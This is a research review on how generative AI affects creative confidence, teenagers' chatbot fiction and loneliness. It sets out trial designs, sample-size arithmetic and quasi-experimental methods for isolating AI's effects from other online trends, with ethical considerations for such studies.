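Seeing work by AI can raise people's creative confidence. Reich and Teeny (2025) showed people jokes, poems, pictures and stories, and people felt more capable of creative work themselves when they thought the creator was an AI (PsyPost, *Artificial confidence*). Labeling factual text as AI-written made no difference (Teeny, *How AI improves your creative confidence*).

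A natural explanation is that people compare themselves with AI and think they are more creative. A student who reads a chatbot's weak joke may think she could do better. If so, the effect should shrink or reverse as people come to admire AI's work, and it may never have applied to an illustrator whose client chose an AI image over hers. To test whether praise for AI's work changes the effect, researchers could show all participants the same AI-made picture and tell only half that it had won a prize. They would also need to record how much participants use AI, because the artists who use it most may also face the most competition from it.

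### Novices and teenagers

AI may help people most when they would otherwise make nothing. Someone who can't draw might finish a comic, enjoy it and start another. In Hosanagar and Ahn's experiment, the students who wrote the weakest stories on their own improved most with ChatGPT, although people with unusually low scores tend to score higher the next time even without help. In *Educational impacts of generative artificial intelligence on learning and performance* (2025), a survey of engineering students in China, 59% said AI had improved their creativity and 11% said it had reduced it.

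Some studies also report rising confidence. *Exploring the impact of ChatGPT on college students’ mathematical creativity* (Liu, Li and colleagues) found that students who used ChatGPT on a creative maths task gained in self-efficacy and interest compared with students who did not. This was a quasi-experiment, so the groups may have differed from the start. In a master's thesis, Roelofs (2025) found that adolescents' creative self-efficacy rose over several sessions with an AI tool designed to guide them through the work, though practice alone could have caused the rise.

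In *How do teens really use AI companions?*, Blake, Velloso and Carter report that some teenagers said role-play with chatbots had made them more creative and improved their writing. The study covered 2,236 posts by people aged 13 to 17 in Character.AI's official online community, written before the company barred under-18s from open-ended chats. Of these teenagers, 59% had created their own characters. One had written a three-book saga through conversations with characters, and another had invented a troupe of travelling actors.

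The posts are good evidence that teenagers can use a companion chatbot to write fiction as well as use it as a substitute friend. They are weaker evidence that the teenagers' writing improved, because nobody tested it, and teenagers who join a fan community are likely to be the most enthusiastic users. Some might have written fan fiction without a chatbot.

### Confidence in oneself or in the tool

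A questionnaire that only asks people how confident they feel about writing songs cannot distinguish confidence in their own ability from confidence in an AI program. Suppose a beginner rates her confidence at 2 out of 10, then at 8 after three months with a music generator. If her rating without the program would still be 2, her added confidence is in the program. If it would be 6, much of the gain is confidence in her own ability.

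*SPIRAL integration of generative AI in an undergraduate creative media course* (2025) measured students' confidence in their writing with and without AI. Both before and after the course, students answered the usual questions about confidence in their writing, then the same questions beginning "with access to generative AI". In Faiella's survey, people's beliefs about their creativity with AI overlapped only partly with their beliefs about their creativity without it. People with more experience of using AI creatively felt more creative with it, which may reflect skill with the tool more than confidence in themselves.

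The experiment by Lee, Yin and colleagues is the most direct test because it measured people's confidence in working without AI. Copying and pasting lowered that confidence, while collaborating with AI left it about the same as writing manually did. So there is some evidence that people can work with AI without losing confidence in themselves, but little evidence that they gain any. None of these studies followed beginners long enough to show whether they would keep making things if they lost the tool.

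### Well-being and making things with other people

Creative activity seems to benefit people. In a 2018 study by Tamlin Conner and colleagues, 658 young adults kept a diary for 13 days, and they reported more energy, enthusiasm and flourishing on days after they had done more creative activity. The study did not test whether seeing oneself as creative improves well-being.

Carson and colleagues come closest to linking AI, creative work and mood. The British adults recalled more positive feelings from working unaided (5.47 out of 7) than from working with AI (4.56). But feelings while making one poem or poster don't show well-being over months, and people had again chosen the works themselves. No study here followed people to see whether a fall in creative confidence or identity led to depression or loneliness.

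AI may also affect whether people make things together. *From humans to AI* cites an experiment in which creative confidence and motivation rose among people who worked with another person but not among those who worked with AI. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* found hints that students turned to AI instead of their classmates, though the study wasn't designed to examine this. However, the teenagers in the Character.AI community discussed their characters and stories with one another, so writing with a chatbot can also give people something to share.

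*Human-AI interaction in the workplace* (Corgnet, Fumagalli and Rezaei, 2025), a registered trial, should give better evidence on motivation. It randomly assigns people to design a book cover with either another participant or ChatGPT. It began in December 2025 and may continue until 2029.

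## Study designs that could separate AI from other online trends

AI chatbots spread while phone use, remote work and time spent alone were already changing. If people grew lonelier between 2022 and 2026, any of these changes could be responsible, alone or together. In *From Social Media to Artificial Intelligence*, Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues (2025) describe a common mistake in research on young people. Researchers plot mental health over time, look for a technology that arrived just before it worsened, and blame that technology. Mansfield and colleagues argue that research on social media often made this mistake and that research on AI could repeat it.

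### Why AI's effect is hard to isolate

Heavy AI users differ from other people in other habits too. A programmer who uses AI for six hours a day may also work from home, see nobody until evening and scroll through Instagram at lunch. Adjusting for such differences doesn't reliably isolate the effect of AI. When Allcott and colleagues applied standard non-experimental methods to the data from their experiment with Meta, the results were wrong in unpredictable directions.

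AI is also now part of other products. Search engines show AI-written answers above their links, and Meta has put its assistant into WhatsApp and Instagram. Someone who says she never uses AI may read several AI answers a day. Mansfield and colleagues therefore expect people's estimates of their own AI use to be even less accurate than their estimates of screen time. AI built into other products is also hard to exclude in experiments. Zhao and colleagues blocked AI assistants by web address, which can't remove AI answers from search results without blocking the whole search engine.

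The effect of giving up AI also depends on what people do instead. Allcott and colleagues logged some participants' phone use. People who left Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on it but only nine fewer minutes on their phones, so about three quarters of the time went to other apps. People who left Instagram spent all 20 minutes they saved on other apps. An earlier experiment based on self-reports had suggested a bigger shift to offline activities. If people give up ChatGPT and watch TikTok instead, a trial measures the effect of ChatGPT relative to TikTok. It may find no benefit from quitting even if ChatGPT had once replaced evenings with friends.

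### Blocking AI, social media, both or neither

A trial with four groups could separate the effects of AI from those of social media. Researchers would randomly assign people to give up AI assistants, social media, both or neither for several weeks. All four groups would experience the same news, weather and rules about working from home, so these couldn't explain any difference in their results.

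The table shows imaginary results on the UCLA Loneliness Scale, where one standard deviation (SD) is about 10 points.

| | Social media available | Social media blocked |
|---|---|---|
| **AI available** | 42.0 | 40.8 |
| **AI blocked** | 41.0 | 38.8 |

The four averages give these comparisons:

Blocking AI, with social media available: 41.0 − 42.0 = −1.0

Blocking AI, with social media blocked: 38.8 − 40.8 = −2.0

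Average effect of blocking AI: (−1.0 − 2.0) ÷ 2 = −1.5

Average effect of blocking social media: (−1.2 − 2.2) ÷ 2 = −1.7

Interaction: −2.0 − (−1.0) = −1.0

The interaction is how much the effect of one block depends on the other. If it were zero, the two effects would add up. Here, blocking AI helps twice as much when social media is blocked too. This could happen if people who lose only ChatGPT spend the time scrolling, while people who lose both services call a friend. An interaction in the opposite direction would mean the second block adds little, perhaps because either one is enough to get people out of the house.

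The −1.0 is the effect of quitting ChatGPT while keeping Instagram, whereas the average of −1.5 includes people who had lost social media too. Researchers often overlook this distinction. *Factorial Designs, Model Selection, and (Incorrect) Inference in Randomized Experiments* (Muralidharan, Romero and Wüthrich, 2025) examined 27 experiments from leading economics journals that combined treatments in this way. Nineteen ignored interactions, and more than half of their results lost statistical significance once interactions were included. Researchers who only want to know the effect of each block while people keep the other technology could leave out the group that loses both and put more people in the other three.

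### How many people the trial would need

Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which they call 80% power. At the usual 5% significance threshold, the number of people needed in each of two equal groups to detect a difference of *d* SDs is

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*².

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Detecting an effect of 0.10 SD, the size Zhao and colleagues found, would take about 1,570 people per group, or 3,140 in total. With half as many, about 770 per group, the margin of error would be 0.10 SD, and the trial would detect a true effect of that size only about half the time.

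The four-group trial could estimate the average effects of both blocks with the same 3,140 people, since everyone contributes to both comparisons. The interaction is harder to detect because it is a difference between two differences, each based on only half the people. Andrew Gelman works through the arithmetic in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). An interaction has twice the chance error of an average effect, so detecting an interaction of 0.10 SD takes four times as many people, or 12,560. An interaction of 0.05 SD would take 16 times as many, or about 50,000.

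A smaller trial, with just enough people to detect an average effect, would have only a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half as large. If it did detect the interaction, the estimate would on average be more than three times the true size.

Measuring loneliness before the trial greatly reduces the number of participants needed. Much of the variation in final scores comes from how lonely people were when they joined, and researchers can adjust for this. If first and last scores have a correlation of *r*, the trial needs 1 − *r*² times as many people as it would without the first measurement.

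| Correlation between first and last scores | Total needed for a difference of 0.10 SD | Total needed for an interaction of 0.10 SD |
|---|---|---|
| No first measurement | 3,140 | 12,560 |
| 0.5 | 2,360 | 9,420 |
| 0.7 | 1,600 | 6,410 |
| 0.8 | 1,130 | 4,520 |

Dropout increases the number of people needed. If the correlation is 0.7 and a fifth of participants leave, as in Zhao's experiment, researchers would need to recruit about 8,000 people to detect the interaction. If they found participants at the same rate as Zhao's team, they would have to screen about 101,000 people. Paying everyone in all four groups the $102.25 that the two-week group could earn would cost about $820,000, but it would rule out pay as the reason for any difference between the groups.

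### Random offers of access

Researchers who can't make people use AI or give it up can still randomly offer it. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which the Chinese online retailer Alibaba offered an AI assistant to randomly selected customer-service agents. The assistant drafted diagnoses of customers' problems and possible solutions, which agents could ignore. Comparing agents who used it with agents who didn't would have been misleading, because the best performers used it less. Ni and colleagues instead treated the random offer as an instrument, which is something that affects the outcome only by changing how much people use AI.

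The same method could work for loneliness. Suppose researchers offer a free chatbot subscription to a random half of a large group. Of those offered it, 60% use AI every day, compared with 20% of the others, and the group with the offer ends up 0.04 SD lonelier. Only 40 in every 100 people changed their behaviour because of the offer, so the effect on each of them is

0.04 ÷ (0.60 − 0.20) = 0.10 SD.

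Unlike target trial emulation, this method doesn't require researchers to measure every difference between users and non-users, but the offer must affect loneliness only through AI use. That assumption would fail if people who would have paid for the subscription anyway spent the savings on going out with friends. The result also applies only to people who used AI because of the offer, not to enthusiasts who would have used it regardless.

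An offer that barely changes behaviour is of little use for estimating the effects of that behaviour. In the 1990s internet experiment, the offer of free access raised the share of households online by only 10 percentage points. To estimate the effect of being online, researchers would have to divide the measured effect of the offer by 0.10, which would multiply any error in that measurement by ten.

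Researchers sometimes use instruments that were not randomised, which rely on stronger assumptions. In *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026) studied the web browsing of more than 200,000 American households. Their instrument was the share of each household's 2021 browsing on sites whose functions ChatGPT could later perform. They estimated that adopting ChatGPT raised the leisure share of browsing time by about 30 percentage points and left time on productive tasks unchanged.

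The method assumes that, after adjustment for demographics and broad browsing habits, browsing in 2021 was connected to later leisure only through ChatGPT adoption. But a household that often visited homework and job-search sites in 2021 might have had more free time by 2024 because someone had graduated or found work. Even a small connection like this would matter, because a household one standard deviation higher on the 2021 measure was only 2.5 percentage points more likely to adopt ChatGPT, so the method multiplies any bias by about 40. The data also exclude phone use and offline activity, so people may have spent some of the time they saved with friends without it appearing in the results.

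### Staggered release across schools or regions

Suppose an education authority wants to give an AI tutor to 60 schools but can train staff at only 20 a year. If it chooses the order at random, researchers can compare pupils who have the tutor with pupils still waiting for it. Facebook opened to American colleges in stages, which allowed a similar comparison, although the order wasn't random.

Without random order, researchers must assume that the early and late schools would have followed the same trend without the tutor. That assumption would fail if the keenest head teachers volunteered first and were also starting lunchtime clubs. Even with random order, the analysis can go wrong if the effect grows over time. Suppose the tutor makes pupils one point lonelier in its first year at a school and another point lonelier in its second. In the second year of the rollout, loneliness rises by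 one point both in schools that have just received the tutor and in schools that already had it. Comparing them would suggest no effect, so researchers should use only schools that are still waiting as the comparison.

Once a company has released a feature to its last group of users, researchers can no longer compare users who have it with users who don't. OpenAI released ChatGPT's web search in stages, ending in February 2025 with people who had no account. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) therefore compares 945 households that had used ChatGPT without an account with 429 households that used Google's Gemini and had never used ChatGPT. Before the release, the two groups' trends did not detectably differ. Afterward, ChatGPT use rose but ordinary web searches did not detectably fall, so the extra use may have taken time from something else. Any change to Gemini in the same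 weeks could have distorted the comparison.

People can also move between the places that researchers compare. *Generative AI and Two-Tiered Online Mental Health Communities* (Zhang, Zheng and Yan, 2026) studied a Chinese mental health website that added a chatbot to its public forum. Patients and human counsellors both posted more afterwards, but some of the activity had moved from a neighbouring forum without a chatbot. If 100 posts move from one forum to the other, the gap between them widens by 200 even though nobody has written more. The study avoided this problem by using a different website and earlier calendar years as comparisons.

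### Bans and outages

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT from 1 April 2023 until late that month. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, used the ban to study more than 36,000 programmers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They compared Italians with Austrians, French and Spaniards before and after the ban. Over the first two working days, less experienced Italians became about 10% more likely to produce any work on a given day, but the effect then shrank.

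Such a comparison assumes that nothing else changed only in Italy at the same time. Public holidays could break this assumption. Good Friday, which fell on 7 April, is a holiday in Spain but not in Italy, although the main estimate only uses data from before then. The comparison also assumes that the ban stopped people using ChatGPT. Some Italians got around it with virtual private networks, which hide a user's location, and *Beyond Code* points out that this makes the effect look smaller. If 30% of users kept their access, a true effect of 0.10 SD would appear as 0.07 SD.

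A similar ban could show whether people ask one another for more help when they lose access to AI, but only if researchers were already surveying them. Nothing records loneliness automatically the way GitHub records programmers' work. Researchers could prepare for a ban by running a small daily survey in several countries.

Outages are more common, but most last only hours. Researchers could use them to study whether office workers message their colleagues more that afternoon, but not whether friendships change. They must also assume that the timing of an outage is unrelated to anything else that affects people's social lives. That assumption would be wrong if ChatGPT crashed because millions of students were using it the night before an exam, when they would be seeing less of their friends anyway.

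### Trials that companies could run

AI companies can withhold a new feature from a random group of users and compare them with everyone else. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026) reports a field experiment of this kind on a chatbot platform. In one version of the analysis, giving the assistant a persona raised the odds of social use by 28%, or 1.3 percentage points, and the odds of practical use by 13%. The measures of use don't show whether people who talked more to the persona talked less to their friends.

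A company could delay voice or memory for a random 1% of new users for six months, then survey them and a similar number of other users about loneliness and time with people. A company with hundreds of millions of users could easily recruit the 12,560 people needed to detect a small interaction, and it could also measure use precisely. For example, Phang and colleagues made about 36 million automated classifications of ChatGPT conversations without anyone reading them, which outside researchers couldn't have done.

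The comparison assumes that people without the feature don't find it elsewhere. If those who want voice switch to a competitor that offers it, the company may not know. Readers must also trust the company to publish unwelcome results. Publicly registering the trial beforehand, including what it will measure and when the results will appear, would make it harder for the company to abandon the trial quietly.

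### Checking for trends that AI did not cause

Researchers can check whether AI use appears to affect a negative control, an outcome it couldn't have affected. Suppose chatbot users in 2026 are 0.20 SD lonelier than non-users. If a survey of the same people in 2021 shows that they were already 0.15 SD lonelier, most of the gap predates ChatGPT. Kreitmeir and Raschky used two negative controls when studying Italy's ChatGPT ban. They checked whether Italians changed how often they created wiki pages or made projects public, because programmers don't use ChatGPT for either. A good negative control must be open to the same distortions as the main outcome. Shoe size would be useless in a study of loneliness because it isn't affected by events such as a breakup, which could increase both loneliness and chatbot use.

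Researchers can also check whether their analysis finds similar effects at dates before ChatGPT launched. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, tested whether people had stopped asking strangers for advice by comparing 26 Reddit communities that give practical advice, on subjects such as law and personal finance, with 90 hobby communities. They then repeated the analysis for 66 dates before the launch. Differences between kinds of community had already been growing at rates as large as the effects that earlier studies had attributed to ChatGPT.

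Communities for idle curiosity had already been shrinking by about 18% a year before the launch. Their posts then fell by 18% relative to hobby communities, a highly significant drop that could reflect that trend rather than AI. In the practical communities, posts rose by an estimated 5%, and the data rule out a fall of more than 3.4%. Earlier studies, including some of other websites, had reported falls of between 8% and 25%. Ibrahim and Zaki also used software to check whether AI-written posts were hiding a fall in human-written ones. They found too few AI-written posts to hide even the smallest decline that others had reported for Reddit.

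This is evidence against one form of displacement, but the post counts cover only the first six months after the launch, when far fewer people used AI. Ibrahim and Zaki also compared 2021–22 with 2024–25, but other changes overlapped with the later period, including Reddit's licensing deal with Google and the arrival of AI answers in Google's search results. The study also concerns strangers, so it could miss someone who still posts legal questions on Reddit but no longer asks her sister for cooking advice.

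Complete logs of screen use would also show how people who give up AI spend the time instead. If they spend 20 minutes less on ChatGPT and 20 minutes more on YouTube, any fall in loneliness probably didn't come from having more free time. But in the Facebook and Instagram experiments, only 25% to 29% of participants provided usable phone logs. Logs also don't show whether people spend their time away from screens with friends or alone, so researchers need frequent short surveys as well.

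Mansfield and colleagues recommend drawing a causal diagram before any analysis, with arrows from each possible cause to its effects. A diagram for AI use and loneliness might have arrows from working from home to both. The diagram shows which factors to adjust for and which to leave alone. For example, if AI makes people lonely by reducing their time with friends, adjusting for that time would hide the harm. Researchers still can't adjust for factors that nobody measured, and the team agrees that strong evidence will eventually require experiments.

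### Effects on friends and shared habits

Randomising individuals can hide a benefit of giving up AI if that benefit spreads to the comparison group. Suppose Maya gives up AI for a trial and starts asking her friend Tom, who is in the comparison group, for help with statistics. If Maya becomes 1.0 point less lonely and Tom becomes 0.6 points less lonely, the measured benefit will be only 0.4 points, although the two friends gained 1.6 points between them.

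It can also miss changes that happen only when many people act together. If Maya's other classmates still use ChatGPT, they may tell her to ask it instead of them. If the whole class stopped using it, students might go back to asking one another. Allcott and colleagues give the same warning about their results, because many people leaving Facebook at once could have different effects from one person leaving alone.

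Researchers can measure how pupils' AI use affects their friends and shared habits by randomising whole schools or friendship groups. In a trial with 90 schools, 30 could carry on as usual, 30 could ask a random half of their pupils to give up AI, and 30 could ask all their pupils to. Comparing the first 30 schools with the last 30 would show what happens when everyone stops, including any change in shared habits. Comparing pupils who weren't asked to stop in the half-and-half schools with pupils at the schools that carried on as usual would show how people are affected when their friends stop.

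Such trials need more people because pupils at the same school resemble one another, so each extra pupil adds less information. The required number rises by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*,

where *m* is the number of people in each school or friendship group, and *ρ* (rho) is the share of the variation in scores that lies between those groups. With 200 pupils per school and a *ρ* of 0.02, the factor is about 5. Detecting 0.10 SD between two sets of schools would then take about 7,800 pupils in each, or 39 schools. With friendship groups of five and a *ρ* of 0.10, the factor is only 1.4, and each side of the trial would need about 440 friendship groups.

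Friendship groups are cheaper to study, but they overlap, so a boy who gives up AI with his football team may also change how his bandmates behave. Schools overlap less, but pupils have friends elsewhere, and blocking AI on a school's network doesn't stop them from using it at home.

### Ethics, data and the shrinking number of non-users

Giving teenagers a companion chatbot to see whether it makes them lonelier would be hard to justify. Taking AI away is usually easier to defend, but it could lower a student's marks or leave someone in distress without the chatbot they rely on for comfort. Researchers could offer human support and let participants stop at any time, but they would need to keep surveying those who stop, or the results would leave out the people who found it hardest to go without AI. Releasing AI to schools in random order raises fewer objections, since every school gets it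 eventually.

Company trials also raise questions about consent. In 2014 Adam Kramer of Facebook and two academics reported that the company had changed how many emotional posts 689,003 users saw in their feeds, to test whether this affected what they wrote. Facebook had relied on its general terms of use instead of asking those users, and the journal later published a statement of concern. Researchers should ask permission before running a trial that might make some people lonelier, even though those who agree will be less typical of users.

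Allcott's experiment is a useful model for cooperation between academics and companies. Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users, and the main analysis included 19,857 of them. The outside academics took no pay from Meta and had the final say over the analysis and the text, and the company couldn't block publication. Mansfield and colleagues say that companies have very rarely given independent scientists such access, and that these projects tend to exclude children. In the same paper, Przybylski and a co-author disclose that they are working on a project that involves Meta, so the academics with the most experience of company data often have ties to a company.

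People can also donate their data to researchers. Laws in Europe, California and Japan let users obtain a copy of the information a company holds about them, so researchers could study several chatbots at once without any company's permission. Mansfield and colleagues recommend this approach, along with a shared collection of survey questions, and reviews that are updated as new results appear. But about a quarter of the people who answered Zhao's follow-up survey didn't share their ChatGPT records, and those with the most private conversations may be the least willing to share theirs.

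Zhao and colleagues warn that trials of first-time use will become harder as the number of non-users shrinks. The adults who still don't use AI will also be increasingly unusual, for example because they object to it on principle or rarely go online. Children are the main source of new non-users each year, but they are starting to use AI young. According to figures from the British regulator Ofcom, quoted by Mansfield and colleagues, two in five UK children aged 7 to 12 were already using generative AI in 2023. Researchers may have to start studying children in primary school to measure their friendships before they first use a chatbot.
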